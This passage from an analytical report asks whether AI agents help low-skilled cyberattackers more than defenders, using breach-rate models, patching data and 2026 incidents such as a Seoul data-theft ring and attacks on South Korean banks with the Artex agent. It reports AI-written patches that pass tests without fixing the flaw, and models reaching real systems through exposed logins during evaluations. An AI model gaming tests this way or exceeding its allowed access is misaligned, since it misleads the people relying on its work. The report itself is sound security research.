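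The matches measure both sides in a common unit, the breach rate, and attackers broke into 13 of the 46 computers. But both sides had AI in every match. Without matches in which only one side had it, or neither did, the breach rate can't show which side AI helped more.

Contests with human attackers have a different weakness, because a team's rank partly reflects who attacked it and how hard. In the college defense contest that The Star describes, the all-AI team finished seventh of 11. Two professionals who relied heavily on Claude Code attacked that team, while their colleagues attacked the students. Anthropic reports that Claude placed 10th of 28 in a 2025 qualifying round, but that the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams.

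### A trial that could settle it

A better trial would randomly assign novices to attack or defend, randomly give half of each side AI, and count breaches. To make the comparison fair, researchers would need to:

- recruit everyone from one pool, with a minimum and a maximum level of skill
- give everyone with AI the same fixed version of the same model, and block AI tools for the others
- pair attackers with defenders at random on identical, isolated networks
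- count a breach when the attacker reaches a set goal, and also when the defender shuts down the service to keep the attacker out

A pilot should come first, so that the researchers can adjust the network until about half of the attacks succeed without AI. At that starting point, equal improvements on the two sides move the breach rate by equal amounts. If AI doubled the odds of a breach when attackers had it and halved them when defenders did, the results would be:

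| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers without AI** | 50% | 33% |
| **Attackers with AI** | 67% | 50% |

Comparing the top-left and bottom-right cells answers the main question. If the breach rate is higher when both sides have AI than when neither does, AI has helped the novice attackers more on this network, while a lower rate means it has helped the defenders more.

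Detecting the effects on each side in this example would take about 130 pairs per cell, or just over 1,000 people. Detecting a modest net shift, from 50% to 60%, would take about 390 pairs in each of the two cells that matter most. People could play several rounds against different opponents, but one person's rounds tend to be similar, so ten rounds from one person provide less information than one round from each of ten people.

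A simple trial is probably affordable. The 80 people who completed the network-defense game in *Bounded Reasoning* came from an online labor market, where each listing was open for less than an hour. But the players only had to choose one point on a diagram in each round. A trial on a realistic network needs much longer sessions and more staff, as in Beltz and colleagues' experiments, so it might be sensible to run a large, simple trial first and then a smaller, realistic one.

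Researchers would also need to test chat assistants and agents separately, because attackers and defenders might tie with one while one side has a clear advantage with the other. They could repeat the matches using agents without people whenever a new model came out, and bring people back when those results changed sharply. The trial would still measure only how often an attack succeeds once someone has chosen a target, not how many more people would attempt attacks because of AI.

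## How do gains in skill turn into more or fewer breaches?

The number of breaches is the number of attackers, times the average number of attempts each one makes, times the share of attempts that succeed. Because these quantities multiply, fairly small gains for novice attackers can produce a large rise in breaches. Better defense mainly lowers the success rate, and only at the organizations that adopt it.

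### A simple model

For each skill tier, the number of breaches in a year is

breaches = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt.

The total number of breaches is the sum across the tiers. In an invented example, 10,000 novice attackers make 20 attempts each and succeed 0.1% of the time, causing 200 breaches. AI then doubles the number of novices, raises the attempts each one makes by half and doubles their success rate.

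| | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 200 |
| With AI, same defenses | 20,000 | 30 | 0.2% | 1,200 |
| 40% of organizations halve their exposure | 20,000 | 30 | 0.16% | 960 |
| Defenses cancel the whole rise | 20,000 | 30 | 0.033% | 200 |

Halving exposure means making each attempt on an organization half as likely to succeed. When 40% of organizations do this, the average success rate falls by only a fifth. Bringing breaches back down from 1,200 to 200 would take an 83% cut in success per attempt. Even if every organization halved its exposure, there would be 600 breaches, three times as many as before AI.

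A trial would probably miss even the rise in the success rate, which is only a tenth of a percentage point. The novices might not notice much either, because their chance of at least one success in a year goes from 2% to 6%, and the great majority still have none.

Adding two more invented tiers shows how much novices might matter to the total.

| Tier | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10,000 × 20 × 0.1% = 200 | 20,000 × 30 × 0.2% = 1,200 |
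| Technically trained | 1,000 × 50 × 1% = 500 | 1,200 × 75 × 1.5% = 1,350 |
| Expert | 100 × 50 × 10% = 500 | 100 × 75 × 11% = 825 |
| **Total** | **1,200** | **3,375** |

Novices' share of breaches rises from a sixth to more than a third, but they could still cause little of the damage if experts pick more valuable victims. If a breach costs $20,000 on average when a novice causes it, $100,000 for the middle tier and $1 million for an expert, total damage rises from $554 million to $984 million, and novices cause about 2% of the $984 million.

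### When attackers switch targets

The third row of the first table assumes that attackers keep choosing targets as before. If they can tell which organizations have improved their defenses, they may go elsewhere. In the extreme case, all 600,000 attempts hit the 60% of organizations that did nothing, and the total goes back to 1,200 breaches. Those organizations would have had 720 if attackers had not switched targets.

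If only half of the attempts on protected organizations shift to other targets, there are 1,080 breaches. Novices may switch targets less than experts because they are worse at judging defenses. But an AI agent that tries many organizations and quickly gives up on the difficult ones would redirect attempts in much the same way.

Attackers could also run short of easy victims. If only 1,000 organizations were weak enough for a novice to breach, 1,200 successful attacks spread among them at random would hit about 700 of them, compared with about 180 before AI. The number of victims would rise about fourfold instead of sixfold, although many would suffer more than one breach.

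The balance between attack and defense can shift differently for one company than for everyone together. A bank that buys better defenses may be safer even in a year when total breaches rise. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* lists five levels at which analysts can assess the balance, from a single system facing a threat to all of cyberspace.

### What an attack costs

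Whether more people attack depends partly on the average cost of a successful attack, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose an unaided novice spends ten hours on each attempt, values his time at $10 an hour and succeeds 1% of the time. Each success costs him $10,000 on average, and many small victims would each yield less than that.

Agents can make attacks far cheaper. Sanabria cites research by the consulting firm NorForge on criminals who gave an open-source agent simple goals and left the work to it. The agent failed about 90% of the time, but the attackers spent only $4.17 per target, or about $50 per success. He calls this inefficient and relatively expensive, which he attributes to the criminals not knowing how to hack. But defenses that halved the success rate would raise the cost per success to only about $100, which wouldn't deter anyone who expected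 to make thousands. These figures come from a few criminals who left their own systems exposed, so more careful attackers may have different costs.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that AI's main danger in this field is that it could make difficult stages of an attack easy. They assess each stage by the time, effort and knowledge it requires and by how hard the attack is to repeat at scale. They propose tracking these factors across a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods.

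Their approach also explains why some gains in skill hardly matter. If finding a way in takes 40 hours and everything else takes 5, an AI that cuts the 5 hours by 80% saves 4 hours out of 45. Cutting the 40 hours by 80% would save 32. The stage that takes the most time also differs by skill level. Knowledge is probably the main obstacle for novices, while an expert who already has it may gain more from help with repeating an attack many times.

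### The case for attackers

The best-known argument for an attacker's advantage is that attackers need only one success. Lohn explains that they can repeat their campaigns until one works, and usually lose little when one fails. In the invented example, an expert who makes 50 attempts with a 10% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once, but a novice with AI has only a 6% chance. The argument therefore applies much better to individual experts than to individual novices, who are dangerous mainly because there are so many of them.

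Novices may lose less than experts when an attack fails. An expert's failure can reveal a secret technique that took months to develop, while a novice who uses public tools has no secret to lose. But repeated attempts raise the risk of arrest because, as Lohn points out, they give defenders more chances to discover and trace attackers. If each attempt carried an independent 0.1% risk of getting caught, someone making 20 attempts would face about a 2% risk, and someone making 1,000 would face about a 63% risk. An AI agent makes it easy to run 1,000 attempts but doesn't necessarily make the person behind it harder to find.

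Lohn also considers whether a weak attacking AI could beat a strong defending one. Suppose the defender finds and blocks a million ways in, and the attacker finds only a thousand. If each side finds them at random, the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, every way in that the attacker finds is already blocked. A novice with a public model seems closer to the second case, provided that the defender has run an equally good model first and acted on the results.

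There have also been too few attackers to exploit all the easy targets, as Sanabria illustrated with the Uber breach. This shortage has mostly protected small organizations with weak defenses and nothing that would attract an expert. They will lose that protection if AI brings in more beginners, and RAND's evidence that AI helps beginners get started suggests it might.

However, AI doesn't automatically give beginners working tools. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that AI has led people to post more supposed attack code online. But much of the AI-generated material is fake or contains no attack code at all, and novices are the least able to tell.

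### The case for defenders

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, disputes the common claim that cyberspace favors attackers. She bases her case partly on the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear facility. That operation required a state's resources, so it is weak evidence about amateurs. The Belfer Center policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* notes that attack and defense require similar skills. If so, a tool that teaches novices on one side could also teach those on the other, and any advantage would depend on what each side can do with the knowledge.

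Defenders own their systems, so they can decide what connects to the internet, who has access and how much data to keep. Lohn notes that large companies with expert teams use this control well but most organizations don't, so AI has more room to help the weaker ones. He suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations might even become harder targets than large ones because they have fewer systems to attack. That would require someone at the small organization to ask for security changes and make them, or a supplier to do it for them.

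Defenders can also look for flaws before attackers see the software. The Belfer Center brief describes a race in which attackers and defenders hunt for randomly scattered flaws, and notes that developers can check for common errors before release. This advantage belongs mostly to software makers, though their customers benefit too.

Sharing gives defenders another advantage. Lohn explains that when one defender discovers an attack technique, the others can quickly receive protection against it, often automatically. Attackers share tools too, but defenders can study those tools. A single fix to a popular program can protect millions of users, and AI seems to be speeding up the production of fixes. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

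Automation matters most for novice defenders, because a program that updates itself protects even someone who has never heard of the flaw. In the invented example, if 90% of organizations received protection automatically and it halved their exposure, there would be 660 breaches. If it cut their exposure by 90%, there would be 228, almost as few as before AI. Training enough beginners to get the same result would be much harder.

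### What happens when both sides get better at finding flaws?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a simple model to explain why growing investment on both sides tends to favor attackers first and defenders later. A system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. Each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other, and no new ones appear. The expected number that only the attacker knows about is

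*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls back to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if both find all 100.

Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect of automated flaw discovery is ambiguous. More discovery may help attackers at first, but automated tools might tend to find the same flaws as one another, which would help defenders. They expect defenders to win decisively if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

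The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone also has to fix it. If defenders fix only a share *f* of the flaws they find, the formula becomes

*S* = *A* × (1 − *f* × *D* / *N*).

The results change considerably.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Attacker's usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 80% | If they fix 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
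| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

In this extended version, the balance starts to move back towards defenders only if they fix more than half of the weaknesses they find. Otherwise, as tools improve on both sides, the attacker has more weaknesses to exploit.

The model fits novices less well, because finding unknown flaws has mostly been a job for experts. Novices have tended to rely on flaws that are already public, so their success depends on whether the victim has installed the fix. Attackers still try old flaws. In early September 2026, Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, showed attempts to attack decoy computers through flaws published as long ago as 2017.

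### Finding flaws and fixing them

By November 2026, people and AI tools were finding software flaws much faster than before. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalog of flaws for the year by November 13. Another tracker counted slightly fewer, but more than twice the 48,150 it recorded for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the new entries to AI.

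The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4% while the total number of flaws has doubled, so attackers have exploited twice as many, roughly 1,400 instead of 670. The share could also rise later, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organizations can now add entries to the catalog. That raises the number of recorded flaws without making anyone less safe. The 1.4% is therefore more useful for deciding what to fix first than for measuring danger.

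For an administrator, this sorting may be one of the most useful things AI can do. Suppose 2% of the year's 100,000 flaws affect his company's products. That is 2,000 flaws, or more than five a day. If attackers exploit the usual 1.4%, only 28 will be urgent. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the affected system and its importance to the business, not by severity scores alone. An AI tool can look up evidence of exploitation, but it needs local information for the other two.

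A VulnCheck researcher says in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) that AI has so far helped more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone makes a fix and they install it, so more discoveries don't necessarily bring an equal benefit to defenders.

Project Glasswing illustrates the delay. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source projects find flaws with its Mythos model. By November 2, its public record of flaws in open-source software listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added 11,813 of those findings and 15 of those fixes in the previous eight weeks. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault,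 2026) reported the same gap.

The 0.6% fix rate from dividing 217 by 37,966 is unfairly low, because Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public and many of the rest still needed checking. Anthropic's own record of fixes also seems incomplete, since VulnCheck counted 442 catalog entries that credit Anthropic, about twice as many as the fixes in that record. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The figures show a serious backlog in open-source software but can't be used to measure the whole project.

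Anthropic doesn't dispute that people are the bottleneck. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic's staff had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. In May, according to The Hacker News (2026), the company had acknowledged that finding flaws was easier than fixing them. The people who maintain the software also have to spend time checking reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

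AI can also write fixes, but novices should be careful with them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models from the first half of 2026 to repair six serious, complex flaws. Few of the repairs blocked every known way to exploit the flaw while keeping the program working correctly. Some passed the tests without fixing the cause. The researchers recommend oversight by engineers who know the code, which a beginner can't provide. Newer models may do better, and the six flaws were more difficult than those that typically need repair.

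### What skill can't speed up

An administrator who fully understands a flaw may still need a manager's permission to fix it, or have to wait until the company can spare the system for an hour. A hypothetical timetable for one update shows how these constraints limit the benefit of AI.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work out whether the flaw affects the company | 3 days | Under an hour |
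| Get approval | 7 days | 7 days |
| Test the update | 4 days | 1 day |
| Wait until the system can go offline | 14 days | 14 days |
| Install the update | 1 day | 1 day |
| **Total** | **29 days** | **23 days** |

If attackers need five days to start using the flaw without AI and one day with it, the company is exposed for 24 days without AI and 22 days with it. The administrator does the parts that require skill much faster with AI, but the company's exposure falls by only two days.

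The obstacles differ by organization. Lohn describes how staff in government and industry can need approval even to wipe an infected computer. The owner of a small shop can approve an update herself, but she may not have time to install it. AI can save staff time, but it can't give staff authority they don't have. If 30 updates arrive each month and an administrator can handle 20, the backlog grows by ten a month. An assistant that halves the time per update would let him catch up.

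Managers may also reasonably want to test updates before installing them, although attackers can use the delay. Lohn mentions the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024. He suggests that better testing with AI could make organizations more confident about updating quickly, and that they can approve some changes in advance so nobody has to decide during an attack.

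Old equipment is harder to secure. A factory may depend on a machine whose maker no longer supplies updates, and Lohn notes that flaws in hardware can be difficult to fix at all. AI could help a novice disconnect such a machine from the internet or limit who can reach it, but replacing it takes money.

### What published risk models estimate

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to quantify these effects. Its model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. The researchers applied it to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing emails sent by amateurs to attacks by a leading state's spies.

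The researchers built each estimate in three stages:

1. They estimated the risk without useful AI from past attacks, industry data and expert review.
2. They asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular security test problems.
3. They drew thousands of random values from the ranges of these estimates to get a distribution of yearly damage.

With the best AI from around October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, but across the scenarios AI did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more.

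| Factor | What the estimates suggest |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Rises in some scenarios, including ransomware against small companies |
| Attempts per attacker | Never the largest cause of change |
| Chance of success | Rises in seven of the nine scenarios |
| Damage per success | An important factor in some scenarios, but not consistently |

The model predicts a large increase in successful ransomware attacks on small companies and a modest one on large companies as AI improves. This fits the idea that AI mostly increases attacks on targets that attackers could already breach.

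The numbers depend heavily on judgment. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

They could compare the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The AI's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded because the risk model multiplies its factors, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the total increase was more than ten times the AI's. The AI also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI model, which makes little sense.

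The amateur phishing result is weaker than it looks because no human experts estimated AI's effect in that scenario, and neither of the two benchmarks behind the estimates tests how well an AI can deceive people. The method may also partly explain the apparent fall in risk for state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The AI often gave narrower ranges than the original data, which removed some of the extreme values and lowered the average.

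The finding about attempts may be out of date. In the simulated experts' estimates, limited infrastructure and the risk of arrest kept attackers from trying much more often. An agent that costs a few dollars per target removes much of the infrastructure obstacle, but not the risk of arrest.

Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards, and they leave defenders' responses out of the model because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. In the invented example with 1,200 breaches, leaving out those responses would be like stopping at the second row of the first table. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and suggest using them to find out where experts disagree. On their evidence, experts disagree most about how many people will attack and how much damage the attacks will do.

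## What do real attacks by low-skilled people show?

Real cases from 2026 suggest that one person with an AI agent can break into far more organizations than before. It is less clear whether that person can be a novice. The alleged leader in the best-documented case had worked as a security tester, and nobody has established how skilled whoever attacked South Korea's banks was.

### A data-theft ring in Seoul

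In October 2026, Seoul police said they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal and internal records. The thefts began in September 2025 and hit more than 90 organizations, including hospitals and private academies, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

The alleged leader, a 32-year-old man, had spent about three years at a security company, where his job was to carry out practice attacks. That puts him in a technically trained tier, well above someone who has never tried to break into a computer. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that he studied arts and sports and told investigators he had learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs.

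At first he searched websites for weaknesses using a tool he operated himself. At the end of August 2026 he began combining a coding agent with Artex, a free Chinese agent that carries out practice attacks. The police figures allow a rough comparison of the two periods.

| | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About 12 months | 44 days |
| Organizations breached | About 30 | 60 |
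| Average per 30 days | About 2.5 | About 41 |

The rate rose roughly sixteenfold. This comparison is more informative than most because it covers one attacker, whose skill probably changed little in six weeks. Police had also been arresting his accomplices since July, so extra helpers probably don't explain the increase.

Still, the figures don't include failed attempts. 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, reports that targeting became indiscriminate once the leader relied on AI. Much of the increase may therefore have come from attacking more organizations, and his success rate could even have fallen.

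The ring was much worse at making money. It demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 victims, but only one paid, sending 300,000 won (about $230). Unless the group also sold data, the agent sped up the break-ins but did not solve the problem of how to profit from them.

The agent doesn't seem to have caused the arrests. Police began investigating in June after one victim complained, and the leader started using AI heavily more than two months later. They caught the accomplices first, then identified him from records of the hacking.

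Many of the victims were probably novice defenders. They included 21 golf courses and 12 private academies, which are unlikely to employ security staff. Few expert hackers would have been interested in organizations like these, so a shortage of attackers used to protect them.

Seoul police concluded that AI is lowering the barrier to cybercrime. They also told reporters that an attack on this scale used to require a hacking group. The evidence supports the second claim better, because the man at the center of the case was already capable of cybercrime before he used AI.

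### The attacks on South Korean banks

From late September 2026, at least nine South Korean banks were reported as targets of another series of attacks. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people and were the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89.

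Most of what the public knows about the attacker comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on October 7. Its researchers found the attacker's AI chat logs in open folders on servers the attacker ran (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026).

The attacker used Artex, which needs a separate language model to direct it. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that this model was mainly DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also worked in Claude Code, sometimes with models from companies other than Anthropic. The attacker did not need the restricted models that set records in laboratory tests.

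The logs contain mixed evidence about the attacker's skill. In one session, the user asked Claude to write a résumé for a security researcher. The attacker may have had training, or only wanted to appear to have it. In another, the user asked where people sell stolen Korean data. An established criminal might already know, but an experienced hacker who had never worked in Korea might need to ask. Leaving the logs in the open was careless, though skilled people can be careless too.

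The attacker's identity is just as uncertain. The résumé described a 26-year-old from the southern Chinese city of Maoming, but the user had earlier entered a birth date that would make the person 19. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and could not confirm that the résumé described the attacker. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). In early October, police were still considering whether a group was responsible.

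Some public statements go beyond this evidence. On October 6, the day before CrowdStrike published its findings, President Lee Jae Myung said AI now let people hack easily without specialized skills. Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026) quotes a Washington Post passage that, by early November, described one 26-year-old man as allegedly behind the attacks. The president may well be right in general, but the bank attacks can't support his claim until someone identifies the attackers.

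CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers claimed more narrowly that AI let one person target many organizations in a very short time. CrowdStrike has a financial interest because it sells protection against such attacks, but his claim also fits the Seoul figures.

The attacks are also notable because they targeted banks, which have security teams, unlike small shops. The head of South Korea's financial regulator admitted that the official response to AI-assisted attacks had been inadequate even in some very basic areas. A large security budget may not help much against an AI agent if someone has left a simple weakness unfixed.

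### Cases closer to a true beginner

Fadilpašić describes a better example of a novice, a person who breached 14 companies while Claude and Codex did most of the work. But this person's vague prompts are weaker evidence of low skill than they seem. Simple prompts were enough in the retest of RAND's challenges, so an expert criminal might use them too.

The unskilled criminals NorForge studied show how inefficient such attacks can be. If the Seoul leader's agent had the same failure rate and cost per target as theirs, his 60 breaches would have taken about 600 attempts and cost about $2,500, roughly eleven times what the ring collected from its only paying victim. His real costs are unknown, but an attacker can breach many organizations and still lose money.

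Some incidents involved no criminal. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Professionals set up those evaluations, so they don't show what a beginner could arrange. But they do show that real systems, not only practice ones, can have weaknesses that an agent can use without a skilled criminal directing it.

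### Skilled attackers use the same tools

Artex later spread from data thieves to spies. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that used it, along with DeepSeek and another commercial model, against several high-value targets. Microsoft reported in October that a hacking group linked to China had used Artex to attack hundreds of organizations. The two companies may be describing the same group.

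If beginners and spies can run the same free AI agent, the gap in their ability to break into systems may be shrinking. But spies still have things the agent doesn't supply, such as a list of valuable targets, people who can use stolen documents and, presumably, more practice at staying hidden. AI could therefore help beginners break in while improving experts' overall results at least as much. No published comparison of incidents separates AI's effect on break-ins from its effect on overall results.

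Artex also shows how hard it is to take a tool away from attackers. After the bank attacks, its developer stopped releasing public versions and made the project closed-source, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). More than six weeks later, Britain's NCSC still named it as the attack framework getting the most attention. People who had already downloaded a copy could presumably keep using it.

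### Why the known attackers may not be typical

Investigators learn most about attackers who make mistakes. CrowdStrike could read the bank attacker's chats only because they were in open folders, and NorForge's criminals left their systems exposed. If an attacker properly removed the evidence, the records might show only an unexplained breach, with no sign of how skilled he was or whether he used AI.

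This can make novices look much more common than they are. Suppose 500 novices and 500 experts carry out attacks with agents, and 20% of the novices and 2% of the experts leave their logs exposed.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers using agents | 500 | 500 |
| Attackers whose logs investigators find | 100 | 10 |
| Share of documented cases | 91% | 9% |

In this invented example, someone reading the published cases would think nine out of ten AI-assisted attackers were novices, when only half were.

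The record also leaves out novices who fail, because someone who spends a weekend with an agent, gets nowhere and gives up is unlikely to interest the police or a security company. So the published cases can show that some people of limited skill succeed with AI, but not what fraction of those who try succeed. RAND's trial and the cyber ranges count failures, but they take place on practice systems.

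Headline descriptions such as "no IT degree" and "used simple prompts" can also fit a capable hacker. A useful case report would state what the person could do before getting AI. The Seoul police came closest to this, because they could compare a year of one man's attacks with the six weeks after he adopted an agent.

### Did attacks rise in autumn 2026?

Attacks probably did rise, but it is hard to estimate by how much from the official statements. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving attack agents, many of them built for legitimate security testing. The agency thought cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to AI models had done a lot to reduce attackers' costs.

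The agency's position had sounded different three weeks earlier. On November 3, its head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can multiply without any increase in the total number of attacks. If a country has 1,000 attacks a month and the number involving AI rises from 50 to 400, AI-assisted attacks have increased eightfold. But if the same criminals would have carried out the additional 350 without AI, no more people have been attacked than would have been otherwise. Investigators also recognize a tool like Artex more easily once they know what to look for, so some of the rise may reflect better identification.

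Japan's figures are more useful because they include breaches whether or not AI was involved. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 7 a day in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. The companies hit in Japan include Daiwa Securities, SoftBank and the convenience-store chain Lawson, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026).

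Better reporting could explain some of Japan's increase. After news of attacks on well-known companies, other firms check their systems and report what they find. In the Seoul case, 15 of about 90 victims, or one in six, had reported the theft. If Japanese victims had reported at that rate in the spring and all of them had reported in October, the count would have risen sixfold even if the number of breaches stayed the same.

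The actual increase was more than sevenfold, so on that assumption even perfect reporting could not explain all of it. But Japan's true reporting rate might have been lower than one in six, and a single breach at a company that stores data for many others can produce many reports. A real rise in breaches still seems likely given the size of the increase, but this doesn't show that there were seven times as many attackers.

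On December 5, the FBI warned about AI-enabled campaigns that, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning doesn't show how many people were responsible or how skilled they were.

The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave the typical attacker nothing he couldn't already get. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks more than it changes attackers' goals. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

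The NCSC's findings are compatible with a large gain for novices, because a capability that is ordinary for a typical attacker can be entirely new to a beginner. If an agent lets untrained people use old weaknesses as reliably as ordinary criminals do, the attacks will look familiar to the agency even though more people can carry them out. The findings are equally compatible with existing criminals working faster, which is what the Seoul figures show.

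The advice about good practice is also less reassuring for novice defenders than for experts. If a golf course's manager has never heard of the relevant setting, attackers can breach its systems through a weakness that professionals have known how to fix for years.

### Has AI helped small organizations prevent attacks?

This question is much harder to answer than the one about attackers, because a prevented attack often leaves no evidence, while a successful one can leave a victim, a ransom demand and sometimes a suspect. For example, an AI tool might persuade the owner of a small shop to turn on automatic updates. If a criminal's agent then finds no way in and moves to the next address, neither the owner nor the criminal may ever know that the tool made a difference.

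On the defending side, police in the Seoul investigation analyzed evidence with a generative AI system they had built internally. At the rate the alleged leader had reached, catching him a month earlier would have spared about 40 organizations. But the police haven't published an estimate of how much time the system saved, so it could have prevented dozens of breaches or none.

Microsoft's studies of its Copilot customers are similarly limited because they began counting once an incident existed and did not separate small organizations from large ones.

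Counting blocked attempts doesn't solve the problem. If a company's security software blocked 1,000 attempts last year and 10,000 this year, the software may have improved, or attackers may have started using agents that try ten times as often. Many of the attempts would also have failed against a company with no AI.

Even a count of actual breaches can mislead, because a good defensive tool also helps its owner notice breaches. Here is an invented example with two groups of 1,000 small firms.

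| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual breaches in a year | 20 | 12 |
| Share that the firms notice | 50% | 90% |
| Breaches on record | 10 | About 11 |

AI prevented 40% of the breaches, but firms that had it reported slightly more breaches than firms that didn't. A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that the tool did nothing.

Breaches are also rare at any one firm, so a study would have to be large. If 2% of small firms suffered a serious breach each year and an AI tool halved that to 1%, a study would need about 2,300 firms in each group, followed for a year, to detect the difference. This estimate uses the same sample-size formula applied earlier to RAND's trial. If researchers heard about only one breach in six, as happened with victims' reports in Seoul, they would need about 14,000 firms per group.

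A company that manages security for many small firms could run such a study by turning on an AI tool for a random half of its customers. Outsiders could check both groups for known weaknesses and carry out authorized test attacks on some of the firms, so that the study would not rely on the firms' own reports. Checking for weaknesses would require far fewer firms than counting breaches, because unfixed weaknesses are much more common. It would show whether AI made the firms harder to attack, but not how many criminals had moved on to other targets.

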